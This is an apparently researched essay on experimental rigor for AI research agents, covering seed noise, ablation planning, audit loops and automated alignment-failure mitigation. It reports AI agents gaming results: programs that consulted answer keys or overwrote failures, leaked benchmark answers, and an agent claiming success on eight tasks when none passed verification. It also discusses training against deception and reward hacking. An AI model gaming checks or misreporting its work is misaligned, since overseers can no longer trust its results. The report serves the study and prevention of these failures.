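A paper's explanation can be wrong even if all its numbers are traceable. In Eulig's particle-detector experiment, several agents misread the first burst of photons. The experiment also tested how agents respond to a false hint. Five agents received background notes containing one partly correct claim and one false claim, that electrons produce a larger share of early photons than muons do. All five measured the share, found the opposite and rejected the false claim.

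One of the five then recommended a different statistic, the spread of photon arrival times. It said that light from different points along a muon's track arrives at different times, spreading the arrivals over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread at 10 metres was only 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons, although the explanation predicts the largest difference at that distance. The agent also dismissed the share of early photons as unreliable, even though muons had the larger share at all three distances in its table.

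Eulig tested the explanation by removing the latest 5% of photons from each event. At 10 metres this reduced the average muon spread from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so most of the spread came from a few late photons rather than from the length of the track. Removing them hardly affected the share of early photons.

Asking agents to criticize their own work had mixed effects. Eulig gave some agents a five-step procedure that included a section on what could be wrong. With Claude Opus 4.6, three of five runs without the procedure ended in a correct-looking result with a false explanation, and none of the five runs with it did. With two Gemini models, both runs with the procedure ended this way.

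Eulig therefore proposes an external check. Someone uses the agent's explanation to make a prediction for a setting that the agent did not use as evidence, then checks it against the data for that setting. This check flags four of the seven false explanations in the study, including the one about the muon's track. Detecting the other three requires a recalculation with a better statistic, which the checker must already know. An explanation can pass and still be wrong, and the success rate of both checks on new cases is unknown because Eulig designed them after identifying the failures.

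All of this evidence comes from one physics simulation. The main model had five runs per prompt and the other models had one each, and Eulig alone classified the explanations. The results show that an agent can respond honestly to evidence at one step and ignore it at the next, but they don't show how often this happens when agents edit training code.

### Self-correction among 936 agents

The most favourable evidence comes from a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, summarized in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about open-weight language models with up to 14 billion weights. The agents shared their code and data and reviewed one another's work. They also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, so readers would not have to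 guess a number's source from the surrounding text.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. In a task that did not require a high score, Kirgis and colleagues had also seen agents drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

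These results are good evidence that agents can keep their numbers tied to the right files when the system around them supports it, but the setup may matter a great deal. In a blinded comparison by two AI judges, the agents' papers scored higher than human preprints for rigour and for how well their claims fitted the evidence. Their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

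Recomputing a number from a saved file also can't reveal a fault in the program that wrote the file. The agents had founded their own journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes had found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

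Reviewers who read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. Running tests was more informative. A guest editor turned 276 reviewer criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

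The agents were weakest at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger can't reveal that kind of mistake, because the plotted numbers do come from the recorded output.

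## A research loop with evidence checks built in

The 936 agents linked their numbers to the right files partly because the system around them required it. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a loop that also checks whether a gain is real and which edits produced it. Its agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tunes the training of small neural networks that steer spacecraft. The checks corrected the agent's choice of settings on both problems it worked on, but did not test its explanations.

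Each network learns by imitation. A conventional solver computes example flights, called demonstrations, and the network learns to reproduce the solver's thrust commands. In the rendezvous problem, the network has 800 seconds to bring a spacecraft to a target. The score is the spacecraft's average final distance from the target over 128 held-out starting positions. In the docking problem, the spacecraft starts on the far side of a sphere that it must not enter. The score is the final distance plus ten times the fraction of time spent inside the sphere. Lower scores are better in both problems.

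### Predictions recorded before each run

As in Karpathy's autoresearch, this agent edits a training script, runs it and reads one number. But it can change only ten listed hyperparameters for rendezvous and twelve for docking, such as the number of demonstrations, training length and network width. Before each run, it must also fill in a form with a hypothesis, an expected mechanism, a comparison with the previous best and a numerical result that would count as failure.

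The loop logs every proposal, including the failures. The agent can't edit the seed, so it can't keep a lucky seed as an improvement. The loop also rejects settings that the agent has already tried, which prevents it from rerunning one recipe until the score rises, although the agent could still get around this rule with a tiny change to the learning rate.

Psychologists call this kind of advance commitment preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, where researchers can also try many analyses and report the best. But the spacecraft loop makes little use of its predictions. It judges each run by comparing the score with the previous best, and the later checks don't use the failure prediction. Jain and Linares don't report how often the predictions came true.

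### Three checks after the search

When the search stops, a separate program audits the result. It first measures the seed noise by training the default settings θ₀ with *K* seeds (ten for each problem) and taking the mean and standard deviation of the scores *f*:

μ₀ = (1/*K*) Σ *f*(θ₀; *s*ᵢ)

σ = √[ Σ(*f*(θ₀; *s*ᵢ) − μ₀)² / (*K* − 1) ]

The program then retrains the agent's few best settings with new seeds. If their new average is μ₁, the gain in units of noise is

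*m* = (μ₀ − μ₁) / σ

It accepts the settings only if *m* is at least 2. In docking, every seed must also produce a policy that docks from at least 80% of the starting positions and never enters the sphere.

The last check is leave-one-out pruning. The program resets one edited setting *i* to its default, leaves the others alone and retrains:

Δᵢ = μ₁ − *f*(θ₋ᵢ)

A negative Δ means the reset made the result worse. If Δ is −σ or lower on one seed, the program keeps the edit. Otherwise it trains a second seed and averages the two Δ values. It keeps the edit if the average is −0.5σ or lower, and marks it for removal if not. Edits that seem useless alone may matter together, so the program then removes all marked edits at once and retrains. It adopts the simpler recipe only if *m* is still at least 2 and the score still meets the problem's target.

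### Rendezvous and docking

The agent ran 57 experiments on rendezvous and 23 on docking. As a control, Jain and Linares also drew settings at random.

| | Rendezvous (metres) | Docking (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 10 seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Agent's best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Agent's audited settings, 10 new seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Gain in units of noise | 15.0 | 5.2 |
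| Best random run | 0.635 (of 60) | 6.46 (of 24) |
| Edits that pruning found to matter | Demonstrations, training length, learning rate, width, depth | Demonstrations, training length |

The second check was clearly worth the extra runs in docking. The network with the best single run scored 0.33 in that run but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A network twice as wide averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so the program chose that one. A loop that keeps whichever run scores lowest would have kept the narrower network.

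Pruning reduced the docking recipe to two changes, the extra demonstrations and the longer training. This recipe still beat the default by about five units of noise, met the target of 0.7 and was safe on every seed. Resetting only the number of demonstrations brought the score back to about 6.6. The learning rate had also seemed important under an earlier noise estimate from fewer seeds, but it no longer did when Jain and Linares used ten.

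The gains over the default settings are beyond doubt, but the default was a weak, untuned baseline that missed about a quarter of the time on rendezvous. Random search's best run on rendezvous improved on it by (4.04 − 0.635)/0.26, or 13 units of noise. Jain and Linares write in their abstract that the gains from undirected search do not exceed the noise on either problem, which is true of docking but not of rendezvous. The agent's lead over random search on rendezvous is about 2.1 units, just above their threshold of 2 for a win. They call this comparison suggestive because the agent's settings included longer training than any that random search drew.

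In docking, none of the 24 random runs produced a safe policy that docked. More than half ran with a filter that corrects dangerous thrust commands switched off, and all of those entered the sphere. The other random runs stayed outside it but never learned to dock. The agent's first run stayed outside the sphere, and the agent kept the filter on throughout, so it did not have to discover this setting. Each problem had only one session with the agent, so another session might give a larger or smaller lead.

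### Noise measured in the wrong place

The audit measures noise on the default settings and uses it to judge edits to a far more accurate network. On rendezvous, σ is 0.26 metres for the default settings but 0.007 metres for the final ones. Half of the default's σ is 0.13 metres, more than the final network's error. An edit could halve the error from 0.20 metres to 0.10, and pruning would still mark it useless.

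This affects one of the paper's conclusions. Pruning marked four edits for removal: batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping and the activation function. Removing all four raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, and Jain and Linares conclude that these edits matter only in combination. The increase is 13 times the final network's seed noise, so the group clearly matters. But it is only 0.35 times the default's σ, so a single edit responsible for the whole increase would also have been marked for removal. The pruning results therefore don't distinguish an interaction from a few modest separate effects. Repeating each reset with several seeds and comparing the results with the noise of the final settings would distinguish them.

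Without the four edits, the recipe is still about 14.8 units better than the default, which is enough to pass the noise test. It must have failed the other condition, the target score, so the program kept the edits.

### The mechanism on the form

The three checks test performance and attribution, but not the expected mechanism, which the agent only records on the form. Suppose the agent lowers the learning rate, writes that this will reduce oscillations late in training, and sets a distance above 0.5 metres as failure. A result of 0.3 metres passes whether or not the oscillations shrank. Testing the mechanism would require a prediction about the oscillations and a run that changes them by some means other than the learning rate, as in the experiments on Adam.

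Jain and Linares suggest, without testing it, that a clean imitation problem benefits more from a larger network and thorough training than from heavy regularization. They say the same intuition applies to docking. The rendezvous results fit this explanation, since width, depth and training length all mattered. In docking, pruning showed no separate effect of width or depth, so the results there support only the part about training.

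The short list of settings makes the audit much easier because every setting has a default, so the program can undo any one edit and keep the others. An agent that rewrites code can make edits that can't be undone separately. The list also rules out leaks like the navigation system's distance to the goal, because the agent can't connect the evaluator to the network. However, the agent can't invent a method, and a person has to add any new kind of setting.

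Some evidence suggests that checks of this kind also help the search. *AIM* (2026) describes a research system with an auditor that flags invalid results and results credited to the wrong idea. On one code-optimization task, removing the auditor lowered performance from 90.5% to 87.6%, even though flagged solutions then counted towards the final score. The evidence for keeping a permanent record of hypotheses and results is weaker. In *YouRA* (2026), replacing such a record with short summaries lowered the ratings that AI judges gave the system's papers, but the drop was not reliably different from those caused by removing any of three other components.

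### Whether agents can plan an ablation

Jain and Linares wrote the audit program themselves, without input from the agent. When edits are less restricted, someone has to decide which ablations to run. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. In one task, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. A panel of three models then compares the proposals with the ablations in the full paper. This task covers 230 ablations across 83 papers. In the other task, the model reads a complete conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with the reviewers' requests.

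The best model, GPT-5.4, recovered 45% of the original ablations, averaged over the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched an original. On a small sample of the first task, ten doctoral students outscored GPT-5.4 by 0.66 to 0.43 on a measure that combines completeness and precision, though each student chose their paper from a set of 15. GPT-5.4 is older than the best agents in the audits of research papers, so the gap between students and current models may be smaller. Giving the model tools and letting it work in several steps did not help.

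Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing to replace it. When the original ablation swapped in another method, they often suggested different hyperparameter values instead. This is a serious weakness for attribution, because the useful control is often a replacement. De and Smith learned more from replacing batch normalization with a single learned number than they could have from deleting it.

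The target is whatever ablations the authors chose to run, so a model could get a perfect score without planning good ones. Someone who reproduced every comparison in the 2017 PPO paper would still have missed PPO's code-level optimizations. The models in the first task also see only the text. Abramovich and Chechik looked for useful ideas beyond the authors' own. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4, 58 matched an ablation in the paper and another 7 were valuable additions. *AbGen* (2025), an earlier benchmark, is easier because it names the component that the model has to test.

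### Two missing rows

An agent may also have to notice that somebody left out an ablation. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, include this among 82 tasks based on the work of a research intern. The agent receives 150 training logs and a draft paper about a model with three components, A, B and C. The draft calls A the primary driver of performance and reports these invented accuracies:

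| A | B | C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0.601 |
| off | off | on | 0.679 |
| on | off | off | 0.780 |
| on | off | on | 0.856 |
| on | on | off | 0.902 |
| on | on | on | 0.981 |

Three components have eight combinations, and the table is missing the two with B on and A off. One of these is the leave-one-out test of A, the component credited in the draft. Adding A alone gains 0.179, and adding B to A gains another 0.122, but the table doesn't show what B does without A. If B alone reached 0.85, for example, crediting A would be a mistake.

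The best pairing of model and software, which used Claude Opus 4.7, solved 68.3% of all the tasks. The instructions for this task ask the agent to list the missing combinations, so it tests whether the agent understands why they matter more than whether it would have looked for them unprompted. Agents miss anomalies that nobody points out. In another task, the agent reviews a paper whose fabricated results all end in the same digit, and nearly every pairing missed the pattern.

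### Systems that run their own ablations

Some agents now plan ablations and run them too. Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, built one for models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. It first gets the published code to run and reproduces the baseline. It then makes a separate copy of the code for each ablation, so that the edits can't interfere with one another. Since it can't afford every ablation, it groups them by hypothesis and picks the group with the highest value of

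average reward + β√(ln(*T* + 1)/*n*)

Here *T* is the number of ablations so far, *n* is the number from that group, and β sets how strongly the agent favours groups it has rarely tried. β is 1.5 times its base value in the first 30% of the rounds and half its base value in the last 30%. The agent therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on the groups with the highest rewards. The reward is the absolute change in the score minus a penalty for computing time.

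The agent identified the critical components of three published models with 93.3% accuracy. Xia and colleagues count a component as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%. That threshold doesn't account for seed noise, and this kind of leave-one-out test will miss redundant components.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses ablations to change the method as well as to explain it. The system it describes tries to improve on published machine learning methods and write a paper about the result. After the system chooses its best idea, one agent plans the ablations, another runs them, and a third reads the results and either approves the method or sends it back for revision. A revised method replaces the old one only if it performs better, and the system then repeats the ablations. Nine experienced reviewers gave the ablations in 33 of the papers an average rating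 of 4.3 out of 5, the highest for any part of the papers. When they compared the ablations with those in papers by people, the rating was 3.3, where 3 means equal.

These ratings are encouraging, but they measure how convincing the ablations look on the page. The agent that approves a method must answer the question, "Is the component breakdown clean?" Revising a method until the answer is yes favours results in which every part seems to help, and some of those results will be due to chance unless the system repeats the final ablations with new seeds. Nam and colleagues also ablated parts of their own system, including the agent that answers reviewers, but their main experiments don't remove the ablation stage, so its contribution to the system's success is unknown. System-level ablations are expensive because a complete research cycle costs about $3,800.

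### Paying agents to refute

Fa and Culjak want agents to focus on attacking claims. Under their standard, a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Either the agent that wrote the analysis or another one has to propose alternative explanations and run the checks most likely to refute the conclusion. Authors would submit a package that runs, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim.

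Fa and Culjak have observational science in mind, especially medicine. An agent with a fixed health survey can only reanalyse it, and more analysis tends to produce more plausible stories, whereas an agent with a training script can remove a component, run the model again and get new data. The argument is therefore stronger for machine learning in one respect, although the runs take far more compute than a reanalysis.

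One existing system already works partly this way. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) introduces POPPER, in which one agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, a second discards irrelevant tests and a third runs the rest. Running test after test until one succeeds would normally produce false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. One standard conversion is

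*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

By this formula, p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 become 2.5, 2.5 and 5, with a product of about 31. If there were no effect, the product would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many valid tests the agent ran. A p-value of 1 becomes 0.5, so a test that fails this badly halves the product. The same method would let an agent add seeds one at a time and stop early, a practice Prime Intellect had to forbid in the speedrun. The 5% limit is no longer guaranteed if the agent leaves failed tests out of the product.

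Fa and Culjak report that POPPER matched doctoral-level bioinformaticians in much less time. They also point out that it works only on existing databases and can misread a real association. For example, it could mistake a statistical link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity for regulation.

A refutation can be as unreliable as the original claim. In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D demonstration, the agent instructed to find no association found none. An agent instructed to show that a design change doesn't help could likewise get that result by leaving the learning rate untuned or stopping the run early. A failed replication therefore needs the same scrutiny as a gain, including checks that the learning rate was tuned, several seeds were run and the code works.

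The choice of critic matters too. According to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), language models that act as judges favour their own output and can rank candidates differently when the order changes. One system the paper describes gives falsification to a separate agent, which helps only if that agent doesn't share the first one's blind spots. Tests are a better safeguard than another agent's opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. Only compulsory checks closed the gap between claimed and verified success.

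For the spacecraft study, the first attempt at refutation would repeat the random search on docking, with the safety filter locked on and training runs as long as the agent's. If some of those runs docked safely, the agent's advantage would be only one of degree. Jain and Linares already list a random search over a matched range as future work, and the original search took only 24 runs.

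## How much evidence each kind of change needs

Every attempt to refute a claim takes training runs, and tidying up a function warrants fewer than replacing the optimizer. The right number depends on the kind of edit and on what the agent claims about it. The table covers four edits an agent might propose.

| Proposed change | Performance | Attribution | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refactor meant to change nothing | Equal outputs and gradients on the same weights and batch, or a score difference within a margin set in advance | Reverting the edits one at a time, but only if the outputs differ | None, unless the agent claims a speed-up; then timings of the rewritten part |
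| A new hyperparameter value | Several seeds for the old and new values, and fresh seeds for the winner | No other edits in the comparison, and retuning of any setting that interacts with this one | Only if someone will use the reason to choose a value elsewhere; then a test in that other setting |
| A new optimizer or architecture part | An equally tuned baseline, equal training time, and at least two model sizes | Removing the part from the final system, and replacing it with something simpler | Measuring the intermediate quantity, then changing it with and without the part |
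| A new reward or data source | Held-out tasks, more than one model family, and a search for leaked test answers | A placebo, such as random rewards or the same amount of ordinary data | Blocking the supposed route to the gain and checking whether the gain disappears |

For a refactor, finding "no significant difference" in scores is not enough, because a test with few runs rarely finds one. Comparing the old and new code's outputs takes less compute and is stricter. The outputs may still differ slightly if the new code adds numbers in another order. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also warns that a fixed seed fixes only the random numbers, and that exact repeatability is often impractical on GPUs. Small rounding differences are usually harmless, but in reinforcement learning they have made training collapse. If the outputs don't match exactly, the agent has to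 show that the effect on the score is small, for example with a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −0.001 and 0.001.

A new reward or data source needs the widest testing, because it can change the model's behavior on tasks nobody was trying to improve.

### The number of seeds

Suppose an agent trains the old and new scripts with *n* seeds each, and runs of either script vary with a standard deviation of *s*. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). A two-sided test with a 5% error rate counts a difference as real if it is more than *z*ₐ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain is *d*, the measured difference varies around *d*. It passes the threshold 80% of the time if *d* is a further *z*_b = 0.84 standard errors above it:

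*d* = (*z*ₐ + *z*_b) · *s*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of runs for each script:

*n* = 2(*z*ₐ + *z*_b)² *s*² / *d*²

Gao and colleagues put the seed noise of Karpathy's five-minute script at about 0.0007 bits per byte. Detecting a gain of 0.001 therefore takes 2 × 2.80² × 0.0007²/0.001² = 7.7, or 8 runs per script, and detecting a gain of 0.0005 takes 31. Training both scripts on one GPU takes 80 minutes for the larger gain and just over five hours for the smaller one. By a similar calculation, confirming that a refactor changes bits per byte by less than 0.001 takes about 9 runs per script if its true effect is zero.

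The formula assumes independent runs, normally distributed scores, equal noise in both scripts, a known value of *s* and a single planned comparison. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends Welch's t-test when one script's scores are noisier than the other's. Estimating *s* from the same runs increases the number needed by about one per script. If the scores may not be normal, *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) suggests choosing the number of runs by resampling existing scores.

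The value of *s* is usually the least certain part of the calculation. Gao and colleagues estimated it by rerunning five configurations with new seeds. If they reran each one once, the 95% interval for *s* runs from about 0.0004 to 0.0017. At the upper end, detecting a gain of 0.001 would take nearly 50 runs per script.

Testing many edits also increases the number of runs each one needs. Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 edits, this lowers the rate from 5% to 0.25% and raises the number of runs needed to detect a gain of 0.001 from 8 to 15. They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. In a comparison of two reinforcement-learning algorithms with five seeds each, two tests found a significant difference (p = 0.031 in the first), although the algorithms actually performed equally well.

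Gao and colleagues' agents used a much looser rule. They accepted an edit at once if it beat the current best score by more than two standard deviations, and accepted a smaller gain if a second seed also beat that score. If the recorded best is the script's true average, an edit with no effect passes about 26% of the time. About 2% of such edits pass at once, and half of the 48% that go to a second seed pass there. Fewer pass if the recorded best came from a lucky run. The researchers introduced the rule to prevent what they call champion pollution, in which one false improvement becomes the baseline for every later comparison. The rule reduces this problem, but an edit that passes still needs a proper test before anyone reports it as a gain.

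### When there is money for only one large run

The formula doesn't help someone who can afford only one run of the full-sized model, so most of their evidence has to come from smaller models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the compute. A leave-one-out study of four components with five seeds per version takes 25 runs. With the smaller model, those runs together need about a quarter of the compute of the one full-sized run, rather than 25 times as much.

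Results from a small model may not hold for larger ones. Some gains shrink with scale, as those of new optimizers may, and others, like that of Khatri and colleagues' 32-bit layer, may appear only in larger models. Testing at three sizes shows whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale, provided the noise at each size is small compared with the trend.

Pairing runs makes small experiments cheaper. Both scripts use the same seed, data order and data split in each pair, so luck that affects both cancels out of the difference. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends it as a way to detect smaller differences without more runs. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

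2*s*²(1 − ρ)

If the two scripts' results on the same seed have a correlation of 0.75, about 8 pairs of runs are enough, instead of 31 runs per script. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot with about ten seeds to measure how much the paired difference varies. Pairing works best for small edits. A new architecture uses the random numbers differently, so the same seed no longer gives the same starting weights, and the correlation may be close to zero.

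Testing in stages saves more runs. Testing 100 edits on eight seeds each takes 800 runs, but running each edit once and then testing the best ten on eight fresh seeds takes 180. If most of the edits do nothing, though, one with a true gain of 0.001 has only about a 56% chance of reaching the best ten. Keeping the best 30 raises that chance to about 82% but takes 340 runs. In the last of their three checks, Jain and Linares similarly save runs by adding a second seed only when the first is inconclusive.

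Small models and short runs can guide a research agent's search, but a separate test that the agent can't influence must decide what counts as a discovery. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* compares research agents to fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. A fuzzer can use the amount of code it has reached to choose its next input, but reaching more code does not prove that there is a bug.

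A single large run can test a change if the team commits to a prediction first. Suppose curves fitted to the small runs predict a final loss of 2.100 with the change and 2.115 without it, and each prediction is accurate to within 0.003. A result of 2.101 would support the change, and a result of 2.114 would count against it. If the predictions were accurate only to within 0.02, the large run would provide almost no evidence about the change. For a new data source or learning-rate schedule, the team can also train to a checkpoint once and continue from it both with and without the change, so that only the last part of the training is run twice.

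### The alchemy dispute

Many engineers would drop the mechanism column from the table. The argument over whether they may do so became famous in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". He was accepting a prize that he and Ben Recht had won at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for an older paper on kernel methods. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarizes the complaint: the field relies on more and more tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly. According to Synced (2017), Facebook's Yann LeCun objected to Rahimi's remark.

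In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He argued that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. LeCun also thought the charge was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years. The networks worked, but nobody could prove that their training would converge, so people turned to methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

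The history supports LeCun's argument against demanding proofs. Adam is another example, since it became the default optimizer even though, as Lipton and Steinhardt point out, the paper introducing it included a convergence theorem whose proof was later found to be wrong. But the inventors LeCun cites did test mechanisms. James Watt improved the steam engine after measuring how much steam the old design wasted by reheating its cylinder at every stroke, and the Wright brothers compared wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They had no complete theory, but they knew from experiments which part of the machine mattered and roughly why. Neural networks, too, deserved to survive because of what LeCun calls "ample empirical evidence", so the example is equally an argument for good experiments.

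Rahimi's side also relies on the premise that poor understanding does harm, which is only partly true. The wrong explanation of batch normalization could mislead people about what to try next, but the layer still sped up their training. Windows on Theory adds that real alchemists made many practical discoveries.

Rahimi and LeCun were partly talking about different things. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a comment from the same week, says that LeCun argues against claims Rahimi did not make, but also makes good points about the separate roles of tricks, evidence and theory. A few months later Rahimi co-authored *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018), which asks for better experiments and argues that the field's empirical rigor had not kept up with its pace, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. The retuned LSTM is good evidence for that argument, and careful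 tuning rather than theory exposed the problem.

LeCun's argument therefore supports using a technique before anyone can explain it, but it doesn't support skipping an ablation or stating an untested explanation as fact.

Critics of weak experiments can also accept results without explanations. D. Sculley, the lead author of *Winner's Curse?*, later wrote *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) with Cukierski and colleagues. It defends public contests and argues that traditional benchmarks can't properly evaluate generative models, because the possible inputs and outputs are almost unlimited and there is often no single right answer. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the older rule behind all such tests: competitors can do anything with the training data, and the test data determines their ranking. This rule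 doesn't require competitors to explain why their methods work.

### Ten alignment failures, judged by results

The best recent case for judging by results alone comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that correct bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. They covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (sycophancy)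 and 96% (reward hacking).

Those figures carry a selection effect, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore added three tests:

- On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains held.
- In audits with a tool called Petri, another model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model for up to five turns. The trained models behaved better for almost every failure and length of conversation.

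The audits are the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and enlarge. Together, the results are strong evidence that the methods work, even without an explanation of why.

There is less evidence about which parts of a method produce its gains. The agents' methods became more complex as the search went on, but among methods from the same stage, the more complex ones scored no better and sometimes worse, so the winners may well contain parts that do nothing. Chen and colleagues did ablate their own system on sycophancy. Without the forum where agents share results, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the literature review it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. But the full system's score differs by 6.1 points between these two comparisons, about as much as the forum seemed to contribute. They ran each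 condition once and call the result only suggestive.

Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper motivating its method, which it could not change once the results came in. This stops an agent from making up a reason afterwards, but a higher score does not show the original reason was right.

A tested mechanism would have helped find side effects. The system rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on some test of general ability fell entirely below the untrained model's. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a required format, Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts, so a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods scored lower on IFEval than the untrained models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no effect, all ten would decline about once in a thousand times. The results are not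 fully independent, since they share prompts and some of the models, but a real loss is by far the most likely explanation. Anthropic's public summary nevertheless says that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". In their appendix, Chen and colleagues more carefully write that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

The target model could state a fact correctly but would contradict it when a user added pressure or a false claim. In its paper on deception, the agent warned that training a model to ignore such additions could teach it to ignore everything added to a question, including legitimate instructions. Its method therefore paired false claims with true ones in identical wording, so that the model would have to respond to whether the claim was true, and included examples of obeying format instructions. The best deception method still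 lost between 9.5 and 12 points on IFEval.

That loss could mean that the safeguard failed, or that any short training run makes a small model slightly worse at following instructions. If the model has learned to ignore added text, it should fail mostly on instructions that come after a question, whereas if it has forgotten some of its training, the failures should be spread evenly. Checking where the failures occur would take a few hundred prompts and no new training, and people would then know where else to look for harm.

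An explanation of why a change works would also help predict how the method behaves in conditions that no benchmark covers yet. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. A model that responds to whether a claim is true should resist kinds of pressure it has never encountered, while one that has learned to discount the end of a prompt should fail when the pressure comes at the beginning. These predictions can be wrong, but people can check them before relying on the method in a new setting.

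### Whether rigor slows progress

In a search of this kind, testing takes only a modest amount of time away from new ideas, because only the winning methods need the full set of tests. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, or about 800 GPU-hours at half an hour each. If each of the ten winning methods had five removable parts, a leave-one-out study with eight seeds would take 240 GPU-hours. Skipping these tests can also slow a search, since agents keep building on edits that do nothing or do harm, as they did in the speedrun until they pruned their recipes.

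A stronger version of the objection is that some tests are too small to detect real gains. With three seeds per script, a real gain of 0.001 in Karpathy's script would reach significance less than half the time, so a team that deletes every edit that fails the test would lose most real gains of that size. Running more seeds would solve this, but so would letting the team keep an edit without claiming that it works. If an edit takes no extra resources to run and is easy to undo, a 60% chance that it helps is reason enough to keep it. The report should then include the 60% figure, and the agent should not explain why the edit works until it has tested the explanation.
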